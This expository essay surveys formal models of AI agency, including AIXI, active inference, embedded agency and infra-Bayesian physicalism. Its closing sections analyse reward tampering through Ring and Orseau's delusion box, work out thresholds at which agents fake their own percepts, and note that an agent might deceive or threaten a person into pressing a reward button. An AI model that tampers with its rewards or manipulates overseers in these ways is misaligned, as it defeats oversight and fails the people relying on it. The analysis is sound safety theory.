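Suppose a courier robot's record of correct rounds fits two rules, visiting offices in alphabetical order and taking the shortest route, because the two have always given the same round. The robot gives the first rule a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Then one office moves, and the rules give different rounds. The robot now assigns a utility of 0.8 to the alphabetical round and 0.2 to the shortest one. If the record gains a correct round that fits only the second rule, the utilities become 0 and 1. A robot that kept maximising its old utilities would make the wrong round. On this account, utility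 maximisation is an approximation that works as long as the precedent changes slowly.

But this departs from the standard model less than it seems to. The standard $J$ stays fixed while the robot learns more about it, and natural selection or a human controller can supply $J$ from outside. A reward maximiser that was unsure which rule earned the reward would revise its expectations in the same way.

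Precedent can also mislead, because a record of only correct behaviour doesn't show which of its regularities matter. If the robot has always passed a fountain on the left, the most probable continuation passes it on the left again, even if the right side would have been just as good.

### Reward as one measure among several

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, keeps reward maximisation but treats it as only one aspect of intelligence. He endorses the open-ended view and holds that no single number, or list of numbers, can capture intelligence as a whole. For the part that consists in achieving goals, he generalises Legg and Hutter's measure to

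$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. $V$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over the time interval $T$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the length of $T$ suits the goal and 0 if it does not. Winning at chess could then count over the length of a game, and growing an orchard over decades. The horizon therefore depends on the goal instead of being fixed for the whole agent. This answers part of the complaint about fixed lifetimes, but someone still has to specify $\tau$ for every goal.

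Goertzel adds two measures. The first divides each result by the computation it took, so an agent that earns 0.6 with 10 units of computation scores higher than one that earns 0.9 with 100. The second measures breadth by how evenly an agent's success is spread over different tasks. An agent that scores 0.1 on each of four equally weighted tasks is as broad as one that scores 0.9 on each, if both use the same resources.

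He also allows goals that assign a number to each possible future history, rather than being expected rewards. The standard model can handle many of these individually, since an environment can give any computable, bounded score as a reward at the last step. Having several goals at once is a bigger change. If one agent does better at growth and another at survival, neither ranks above the other without a rule for trading off the two goals.

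In Goertzel's formula, the agent receives goals through an extra input channel, and the formula does not explain where they come from. Goertzel argues separately that an advanced system will need to revise its own goals, and that formal objectives make sense only together with the practical situation in which the system grows.

### Preferred states in place of rewards

Active inference is a more formal relative of these views. The theory comes from attempts to describe how living things keep themselves within a range of favourable states. The agent has no reward signal. Instead it has a probability distribution $C$ over states or observations, which gives high probability to those it prefers. It chooses actions that make its predicted future resemble this distribution. If it can observe states directly, it minimises

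$$G(\vec a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)\,\|\,C(\vec s)\bigr],$$

where $Q$ is its prediction of the states $\vec s$ that will follow the actions $\vec a$. The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stands for a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is 0 if they match exactly. If the states are partly hidden, a second term penalises plans that lead to ambiguous observations.

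Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when such an agent behaves like a reward maximiser. They translate a reward $R$ into preferences by setting $C(s)$ proportional to $e^{\beta R(s)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for high rewards. Suppose a delivered parcel has a reward of 1 and an undelivered one has a reward of 0. One plan always delivers the parcel, and the other delivers it 70% of the time.

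| Strength of preference | Preferred chance of delivery | $G$ for the certain plan | $G$ for the 70% plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 73% | 0.313 | 0.002 | 70% plan |
| $\beta=3$ | 95% | 0.049 | 0.338 | Certain plan |

With $\beta=1$, the agent chooses the less reliable plan because that plan's outcomes are spread almost exactly as the agent prefers. The agent even prefers this plan to getting the plan's best outcome for certain. Scoring outcomes alone cannot reproduce this preference, because the plan's expected score is an average of its outcomes' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

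The difference disappears as $\beta$ grows without limit. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the action sequence with the lowest $G$ also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states.

That result compares fixed sequences of actions, but a good agent reacts to what it sees on the way. In the playground slide example, suppose resting gives a reward of 0.41 per step and everything else stays the same. Resting twice is then worth 0.82, which is less than the 0.84 for climbing and choosing at the top, but more than the 0.8 for committing to the slide in advance. Standard active inference scores fixed sequences, so in the limit the agent rests. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for a horizon of one step, and say that it is not optimal for longer horizons.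 They also prove that a recursive version, sophisticated inference, is optimal for any finite horizon. It works backwards from the last step, as expectimax does, and in this example the agent climbs.

The proofs assume that the agent knows the environment's probabilities and calculates its beliefs exactly. In practice, sophisticated inference usually uses approximate calculations, so the rewards it obtains depend on how accurate those calculations are.

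Active inference therefore offers a different kind of objective, but it does not by itself explain how goals form. In the proofs, the designer supplies both $C$ and the horizon. Da Costa and colleagues point out that an agent can also learn $C$ from experience, but it then needs a prior and a rule for updating that prior.

### Whether boundary and goal are facts about a system

All these accounts need a way to identify an agent's boundary and its goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment but none of an agent. A particular learning algorithm cannot serve as that model, because it is only one example of an agent. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reply with ideas from evolution and thermodynamics, and consider the problem of agency the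 root of the other two dogmas, which concern learning and reward.

A more sceptical answer is that there may be no single fact to model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent. They argue that an observer must make some choice about how to describe the system before judging whether it meets each condition.

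| Condition | A case where the answer depends on the description |
|---|---|
| It has a boundary | A person feels the way with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person |
| It is the source of its actions | A wall seems to fall by itself if the observer leaves out the wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | A rock on a slope can count as having the goal of rolling down |
| It adapts | A rule that always gives the same response to the same input can count as adaptive or as fixed |

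In a learning program built from a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that an observer has to choose a description, but not that the choice is arbitrary, as they claim. Some descriptions may be much better than others, and they themselves suggest comparing descriptions by how well they predict. A property can also be real even if it depends on the choice of description, just as speed is real even though it depends on a frame of reference.

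Their argument conflicts with Weinbaum and Veitas's claim that the individuality of a formed system does not depend on an external observer. In the network model, the strength of the links within a cluster is a fact about the network, but somebody first has to decide what counts as an element and which of its states to record. The gardening partnership is a cluster of two if the elements are people, but each neighbour is already an enormous cluster if the elements are cells.

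### Redescribing behaviour as reward maximisation

A defender of the standard model can reply that any behaviour maximises something. For any policy $\pi$ that always picks a definite action, let $u$ be 1 if every action in a history is the one $\pi$ would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ maximises $u$. This construction works for the neighbours, the animal with many selectors and the agent that prefers a 70% chance of delivery, because $u$ scores the choice of plan as well as the result.

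This is mathematically correct but explains very little. Abel and colleagues note that a reward of zero at every step is consistent with any behaviour. The score $u$ is just as uninformative, since it restates the policy and adds no new predictions. To be useful, a goal has to be simpler than the behaviour it describes or predict what the system will do in new circumstances. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a useful goal to attribute to a working thermostat, because it predicts that the heating will come on when someone opens a window. Attributing the goal "roll downhill" to a rock adds nothing to the physical account of its motion.

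The reply also assumes an existing boundary between agent and environment, because $u$ is a function of actions and percepts. An observer could write one score for each neighbour and another for the partnership, but early in the argument there is no partnership to score. Redescription can therefore describe a goal that changes while the agent stays the same, but not the formation of the agent.

Defenders have a stronger argument when they say these accounts rank agents less precisely. Weinbaum and Veitas propose that the intelligence of a system that is still forming depends on how strongly its parts affect each other and on how many different things the whole can do, but they do not say how to combine the two. Suppose three groups each contain four switches, and every switch is on half the time. The table uses simple measures from information theory in place of Weinbaum and Veitas's.

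| Group | Variety of states (bits) | Shared information (bits) | Variety × shared | Variety × shared² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two matching pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All identical | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

One formula ranks the matching pairs first and the other ranks the identical switches first, and the theory doesn't determine which formula is right. Legg and Hutter's standard measure is more precise, since it compares any two policies given a fixed reference machine. But that measure's theory also leaves the choice of machine open, and Leike and Hutter's result on bad priors means that changing the machine can move any computable policy close to the top.

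On balance, the reply is stronger against the demand for new mathematics than against the complaint about scope. ACI keeps a fixed standard and expected utility, and active inference agrees with reward maximisation in a well-defined limit. Weinbaum and Veitas depart further from the standard model, but their theory is the least developed mathematically. They hold that nobody can predict the result of an individuating interaction.

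If someone did write down exact, computable rules for such a network, AIXI's prior would include the network as an environment, and AIXI could learn to predict which individuals and goals would form there. AIXI itself would still be outside the network, with a boundary and a reward channel that the process did not produce.

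## Modelling the whole agent as part of its world

The most radical critics of the standard model think AIXI's main fault is that it is outside its environment. Real agents are made of the same material as their surroundings, and these critics think a theory that ignores this leaves out what matters most.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to understand, has no clearly defined input and output channels, can change how she thinks, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally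 good theory of agents like Emmy, whose code, memory and computation are part of the environment.

They object that AIXI defines intelligence only by making the agent far bigger than the worlds it learns about. Nobody can run AIXI, but they don't count this against it, since a theory can be useful without being practical. An embedded agent faces different kinds of problems, which a scaled-down AIXI would not solve.

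### What the dualistic model cannot express

Defenders can treat many kinds of damage as facts about the environment. If the courier robot loses a wheel, the environment stops responding to the command "drive". Damage to memory or code is harder to include, because the environment can't change either. It can send misleading observations, but it can't make AIXI forget which offices it has visited.

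Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take high risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or its computing device. For example, it would see no reason to keep its memory card away from a magnet.

The standard model also leaves out computing resources. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long the calculation takes. Because the environment receives only the action, it can't reduce the reward according to how much computation the agent used. A real robot's planning drains its battery and may tie up the processor it needs for steering.

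AIXI also has no origin; it exists from step 1 and can't treat its own existence as something to explain. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out that people favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and then use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. An agent that takes its own existence for granted can't reason this way.

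Missing probability and zero-reward states can represent the end of an agent's percepts, but not the destruction of its program. They also cannot represent partial destruction, such as when a robot burns and someone restores it from a backup containing half its memory. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy suggests that modifying an agent can be seen as a special case of destroying it, because something different exists afterwards.

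### Moving the agent into the environment

Orseau and Ring move the agent into its world in three steps. They first combine Legg and Hutter's measure with bounded optimality, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in the 1990s. Bounded optimality compares only the programs that a particular machine can run. The machine runs a program for a fixed time at each step, say 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one by then.

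In the first step, the agent can rewrite itself. Its program $\pi_t$ has $\tilde t$ units of computing time and $\tilde l$ bits of space, which must hold both its code and its memory. It outputs an action $a$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. If $h$ is the history so far and $o$ the next observation, the value of the program is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(hao)+V(\pi_{t+1},hao)\bigr].$$

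The two sums average over what the program might output and how the environment might respond. The bracket adds this step's weighted utility to the value of the next program.

The program receives only the latest observation, so it has to write anything it will need later into its successor. After visiting the third office, the courier robot outputs a new program with "office 3 done" written in it. A longer planning routine leaves less room for such notes. But the environment responds only to actions, so the agent is still the only thing that can change its code.

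The second step removes this protection by storing the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program comes next. The robot may propose the program with its new note, but an engineer may add software for a better camera, or a magnet may scramble the program. Orseau and Ring had already let the environment modify an agent's code in 2011. The environment can also write observations directly into the program and read actions from it, so the equation no longer needs separate symbols for them.

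An agent of this kind can predict that people will upgrade its code. Orseau and Ring say that neither AIXI nor Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can do this, even in principle. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. However, the agent's program still runs on an unlimited computer outside the world, which returns the answer at once.

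### An environment that penalises one agent

If the environment can read the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any given agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1 at every step.

In the dualistic model, two programs that always act alike must receive the same reward. When the whole agent is modelled as part of its world, a program can receive no reward while a copy with one extra, unused line of code receives the maximum. The penalised agent may be unable to escape the penalty by rewriting itself, because the environment can keep a record of its original program.

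This result rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but an agent could still be best on average. A universal prior gives little weight to the environment that penalises a complicated agent, because the environment's program must include a description of that agent. A program of about the same length describes the opposite environment, which rewards only that agent.

### An agent that its world computes

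In the third step, the environment also runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring picture the world as a single Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory. The time limit $\tilde t$ disappears, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent's actions can also improve or damage the physical device it runs on.

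The final definition is shorter than the ones before it:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | The program that the designer installs |
| $\pi_t$ | Whatever occupies the agent's place at step $t$ |
| $\pi_{<t}$ and $\pi_{1:t}$ | The contents of that place before step $t$, and up to and including step $t$ |
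| $\Pi$ and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ | All programs, and those of at most $\tilde l$ bits |
| $\rho$ | The environment, as the probability of each next content given the earlier ones |
| $u$ | The utility of a sequence of contents, between 0 and 1 |
| $\gamma_t$ | The weight of step $t$, with all weights adding up to 1 |
| $V$ | The expected sum of weighted utilities still to come |
| $\pi^*$ | The best initial program |

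Without the limit $\tilde l$, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first step, and afterwards the program can grow or shrink as the world allows.

A tiny world illustrates the calculation. It has one memory slot, which contains 0, 1, 11 or nothing. The designer may install at most one bit, so $\tilde l=1$.

| Slot now | Slot at the next step |
|---|---|
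| 1 | 1 (50%) or empty (50%) |
| 0 | 11 (40%) or empty (60%) |
| 11 | 11 |
| Empty | Empty |

Let the utility be 1 whenever the slot contains at least one 1, and 0 otherwise. Steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a weight of 1/3, and no other step counts. If the designer installs 1, it is still there at these steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so its value is

$$V(1)=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18\right)=\tfrac{7}{24}\approx0.29.$$

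If the designer installs 0, it has a 40% chance of turning into 11, which then lasts. The value of installing 0 is therefore $\tfrac13(0.4+0.4+0.4)=0.4$. The better initial program is 0, although it doesn't contain the 1 that utility depends on.

The next table changes the utility or the weights but leaves the world as it was.

| What earns utility | Steps that count | Value of 1 | Value of 0 | Better program |
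|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 in the slot | 2, 3 and 4 equally | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Any 1 in the slot | Only 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Exactly one 1 | 2, 3 and 4 equally | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |

The utility function and the horizon decide which bit is better, but a single bit has no room to store either of them.

The definition maximises only once, over the initial program, whereas expectimax maximises at every step because the agent keeps choosing. After the program is installed, the world's workings determine everything that happens. Orseau and Ring accept this and say that only those who define the initial program exercise genuine choice. They add that programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions.

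### The heart pattern

Orseau and Ring also imagine an agent in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent's initial program is a square of $\tilde l$ cells that the designer can set freely. The surrounding cells may be in any state.

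Somewhere in the square is a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 at every step while the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit the heart and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the largest expected number of steps. (Because the weights $\gamma_t$ must add up to 1, this is strictly a weighted count, and somebody still has to choose the weights.)

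If the square is large enough, the best design may have to detect gliders, learn where they come from and move out of the way. But the score depends only on the heart's survival. In the Game of Life, small patterns called eaters can absorb an incoming glider and then regain their shape. If all the gliders arrived along a few known paths, a design that shields the heart with a row of eaters might score as well as one that learns. Whether a high score requires intelligence therefore depends on how varied the dangers are.

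The example also shows how quickly the agent's boundary can become unclear. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and after a few steps the agent's cells may be thoroughly mixed with the rest. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest reading the later $\pi_t$ as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. The window can even cover the whole grid, with a utility that counts all live cells.

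This makes it possible to ask questions that cannot be stated in the standard model: which part of the computation is the agent, what counts as its death, and which worlds were most likely to produce it. Orseau and Ring do not answer these questions.

### An objective outside the agent

Orseau and Ring observe that the utility and horizon functions are critical in defining the best program but are "not necessarily represented" within it. The designer cares about how long the heart lasts, but the winning square of cells might contain a plan for protecting the heart or might just be a good wall. The model now includes the agent but still leaves its objective outside.

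There are good reasons to keep the agent separate from the objective used to score it. Tests are usually separate from the things being tested. For example, engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load although the bridge contains no description of the test. The separation also puts programs with explicit goals, mistaken goals and no goals on the same scale, and it leaves open whether having a goal improves a program's score. If each program were scored by its own objective, a program whose objective was satisfied by anything would get full marks.

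The utility function $u$ is also more expressive than a score for histories of actions and percepts. It depends on the program itself, so it can equal 1 as long as the code is unchanged.

However, the model doesn't account for changes in an agent's objective. Suppose a fault turns the courier robot's list of offices to visit into a list of offices to avoid. The equation includes the new bits, and if $u$ counts deliveries, the robot's value falls. But nothing in the equation identifies those bits as the robot's objective. A theory would need a function $G(\pi_t)$ that takes a program and returns the goal it pursues. The utility could then reward the robot for keeping $G(\pi_t)$ equal to $G(\pi_1)$. Orseau and Ring don't provide such a function, and Abel and colleagues' argument that goals depend on an observer's description would apply to any such function.

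The equation also keeps the outside standard $u$ fixed, although real programmers are part of the environment and may change their minds while the agent is running.

A measure of intelligence needs a fixed standard, so it is reasonable to keep the objective outside the program. But a model of an agent together with its objective should also describe what goal, if any, the program itself pursues, and this model leaves that out.

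### The designer's view from outside

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. Embedded agents cannot step outside their universe to do this. The definition also does not address how an agent should reason about itself. It ranks programs by their results, and the best program handles self-reference to whatever extent improves those results.

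They make a related point about decision problems in general: anyone who asks which agent would do best in a given situation has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, which is most of the work of posing the problem. Orseau and Ring allow the boundary to disappear after the first step, but the search for $\pi^*$ still requires a hole of $\tilde l$ bits at the start.

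A possible reply is that real designers also live inside the world, and $\rho$ can be their best estimate of it. But then the designers are embedded agents who must choose $\pi_1$ with limited knowledge and computing time, and the equation doesn't specify how.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that the final version of the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The equation applies to a candle flame as well as to a robot, since both are patterns that the world carries forward from one step to the next. AIXI's formula describes a method for choosing actions, but the equation for $\pi^*$ doesn't describe how the best program would choose them. Wyeth and Hutter prefer models that stay closer to AIXI.

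Orseau and Ring concede some of this. They say that hiding the interaction loop makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, which may be a step backward for specialised AI. They also say that people know too little about $\rho$, the universe they live in. Ten years later, Kosoy told Filan that the approach had problems and "did not really take off".

### A loss defined over computations

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, divides the task into two problems. An embedded agent must use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it, and it must achieve its goals in that universe. The equation for $\pi^*$ gives no method for either. Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is an attempt to supply methods for both.

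The starting point is a flaw in how dualistic agents apply Occam's razor. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, but an agent like AIXI has to predict its own percepts. Its hypotheses therefore also need "bridge rules", which translate the state of the universe into, for example, the pixels of a particular camera.

Suppose someone throws a towel over a dualistic agent's camera. To the agent, "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than "the laws of physics stay the same", because blackness is easy to describe in terms of pixels. The agent therefore gives the first hypothesis a noticeable probability. In terms of particles, the same hypothesis is extremely complicated, because it has to single out one camera from everything else in the universe.

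Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the universe without reference to any observer. Each is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent locates itself by checking where the universe runs the agent's source code, and on what inputs. If the universe runs the code on the input "red room", the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. A hypothesis in which the code never runs has almost no influence on the agent's choices, so the agent favours hypotheses that explain its existence.

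Kosoy and Appel define what it means for a universe to run a program by comparing the physical worlds that would go with the program's different possible outputs. If the worlds look the same whatever the output, nothing shows that the program is running. This would be the case if a program output 0 or 1 and neither a lamp nor anything else depended on the result.

| If the output is | Lamp is green | Lamp is red |
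|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The two rows share 30% green and 10% red, so they overlap by 40%. Under the theory, the probability that the universe runs the program is therefore at least 60%. With no overlap, it would be 100%.

This comparison requires uncertainty about the program's output, which is one reason for the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory. As in Wyeth and Hutter's work on ignorance, the agent's belief is a kind of credal set, and the agent plans for the worst case.

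The agent's objective is a loss function, which it tries to minimise:

$$L(y,\alpha),\qquad y\in\alpha.$$

Here $y$ lists the output of every program, and $\alpha$ is the set of all such lists that fit what has physically happened. A smaller $\alpha$ means the physical world determines more facts about computations. Actions, percepts and the agent's location do not appear in the formula. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, adds that two physicalist agents can therefore have exactly the same objective even if their bodies and sensors differ, whereas it is hard to define what it means for two dualistic agents to have the same objective.

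Kosoy and Appel use the Game of Life to show how such a loss works. Suppose the objective is to have as many gliders as possible. A history of the grid counts as real if the universe carries out the computation that produces it, whether on a laptop or in somebody's head. The loss depends on the best real history, with any part that nobody has computed filled in the worst possible way. If one computer runs a history with three gliders and another runs one with seven, only the history with seven counts. This objective doesn't mention the agent, whereas a selfish objective, such as the agent's own happiness, has to refer to the agent's source code.

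### The limits of physicalist objectives

The original theory places a strange restriction on objectives, which is that the loss must never increase when the universe runs more computations. This is because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal more computations, so the agent can be sure that some programs are running but never that a program isn't running. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. More generally, no world can be worse than nothing at all. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem able to imagine worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory.

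Ogren removes the restriction by keeping, roughly, only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more than the evidence requires. Kosoy and Appel had considered a shortcut of this kind. They warned that more detailed hypotheses would then no longer reliably narrow the agent's beliefs, and they expected this to harm its ability to learn.

The theory is also closer to the dualistic model than it first appears. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a boundary between agent and environment exists, and the environment does not simulate the agent, the physicalist loss agrees with the ordinary one. They also say that a selfish physicalist agent can be redescribed as a dualistic agent with an unusual prior that has to contain the agent's own source code. Kosoy told Filan that researchers could begin to study self-improvement without the physicalist part of the theory, which matters more for questions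 about the prior.

Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of intelligence. It compares the policy a program carries out with random policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well on the loss $L$, the program scores 10 bits, and each halving of that fraction adds a bit. The measure takes the program and the loss function as separate inputs. A selfish loss can refer to the agent's code, but the code does not have to contain the loss. $L$ stays the same even if the agent rewrites its own goals.

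## What a reward maximiser does when its inputs and code can be changed

If the courier robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, its total reward equals the number of deliveries only if nothing else can trigger the reward signal. Legg and Hutter kept the reward system out of the agent's control for this reason. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this restriction in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), one on agents that can rewrite their own percepts and one on agents that can rewrite their own programs.

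### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designer cares about. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and can alter every percept before the agent receives it. Each action also has two parts, an instruction for the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know beforehand that its actions work this way, but it can find out by exploring.

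The box represents any way an agent can directly control its own inputs. For example, a real robot might rewire the hardware that issues its rewards or hold a photograph in front of its camera.

All of this fits within the dualistic model, because the inner environment and the box together form one ordinary environment for the agent, and AIXI's prior already includes it. The difficulty therefore arises even when the agent's code is outside the world.

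Suppose a reward-seeking agent thinks the box exists with probability $P$, and expects an average reward of $r$ per step if it leaves the box alone. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this earns 1 per step, and if not, it earns at least 0. Leaving the box alone earns $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box whenever

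$$P\cdot 1>P\,r+(1-P)\cdot 1,\qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $r=0.9$ it is about 91%.

The agent may start using the box much earlier, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. If programming a nonexistent box has no effect, the agent still receives 0.5 when there is no box. The expected reward from using the box is then $P+(1-P)\times0.5$, which is more than 0.5 for any positive $P$, even 1%. A high reward for honest work raises the threshold in the formula, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep working.

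### Agents with other goals

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others that plan in the same way but have different utilities and horizons.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its percepts satisfy some goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see a delivered parcel, and the agent needs 3 steps to fake those percepts with the box or 10 steps to get the parcel delivered. If the agent assigns probability $P$ to the box working, faking the percepts is worth at least $P/2^3$, while a real delivery is worth at most $1/2^{10}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/2^7$, which is less than 1%.

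The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each percept it predicts correctly. A universal predictor makes roughly as many errors as the number of bits needed to specify its environment. Specifying "some world with a delusion box" takes fewer bits than specifying the exact world the agent is in. If the first takes 20 bits and the second 1,000, the agent knows about the box after about 20 errors, when it might still make hundreds more in learning about the world. It then programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

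The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out candidate environments with as much total prior weight as possible. It can learn about the box from a percept it wrote itself, but it can't learn anything about the inner environment that way, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and is scored on what a learner would have ruled out. They claim only that this agent won't use the box consistently, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

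Ring and Orseau liken the reward seeker's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It needs to falsify only the reward and can let the camera image through. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker also have to replace the image, so they blind themselves.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent behaves as designed, but few designers want only knowledge. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent used to deliver parcels might open them instead if it would learn more that way.

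In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard observes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. The conclusion about the reward seeker depends little on a complete proof, because an agent that maximises the number it receives will set that number to its maximum if it can do so easily, exactly as its formula requires. It would even score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure for doing this, since the measure counts rewards as they reach the agent, and a deluded courier receives more of them than a working one.

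### Whether the reward is within reach

A defender of the model can object that an agent may have no physical way to reach its reward channel. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, and no sequence of moves could change how its programmers scored a game, so more computing power would not have helped it tamper with the score. Even if an agent can reach its reward channel, doing the task may be easier than corrupting the channel, so tampering isn't necessarily likely just because it is possible.

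This is a fair objection to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser will deceive itself. However, the amount of protection needed depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and tampering would take $n$ steps without reward but raise the reward to 1 per step afterwards. The calculation is the same as for unrewarded work that doubles later rewards. At step 100, an agent with the nearly harmonic weights would therefore spend thousands of steps on tampering, while one with geometric weights and $\gamma=0.99$ would spend fewer than a hundred. Longer horizons make the agent less short-sighted, but they also make it willing to break into better-protected channels.

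Narrow agents are also easier to isolate. A chess program can play just as well when cut off from its scorers, but an agent that runs errands for people has to be able to affect them. If a person rewards it by pressing a button, it might deceive or threaten that person into pressing it instead of pleasing them.

### The offer to become a simpleton

In Orseau and Ring's companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the agent outputs its next program along with each action, as in their later work on embedded agents.

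If the environment can't see an agent's program, the agent gains nothing by becoming simpler, since it can keep its program and copy whatever actions a simpler one would take. It also judges each possible successor by its current utility function, so it rejects changes that would lead to worse results. Changes to the utility function itself raise further problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) cites Orseau and Ring among others for the claim that an agent can avoid harming itself if it changes itself directly and the effects are predictable. The paper's own test involves an indirect change, in which an agent on its way to some gold can drink whisky that makes most of its later actions random.

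Orseau and Ring also consider an environment that can read the agent's program. They imagine a trusted scientist who offers an operation that brings eternal happiness but leaves the patient "as intelligent as a stone", and they call this the Simpleton Gambit. In the model, the environment gives the agent a reward of 1 for ever if the agent replaces its program with one that always chooses action 0. The agent can no longer get this reward just by copying the simpleton's actions, because the environment checks the code.

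The reward seeker accepts once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-r)$ to the offer being genuine. This is the same threshold as for the delusion box, since the comparison is the same. The pessimistic side of the comparison is more realistic here, because a simpleton that has accepted a false offer can't choose to do anything else, whereas an agent that tries to program a nonexistent box can go back to work.

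The change here is direct and its effects are predictable, so the claim in *AI Safety Gridworlds* holds only if "harm" means a lower reward, and by that standard the agent is right to accept the change.

| Agent | Uses the delusion box? | Accepts the simpleton offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Yes, if faking is quicker | Yes, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Unclear |
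| Knowledge-seeking | Not consistently | Yes |

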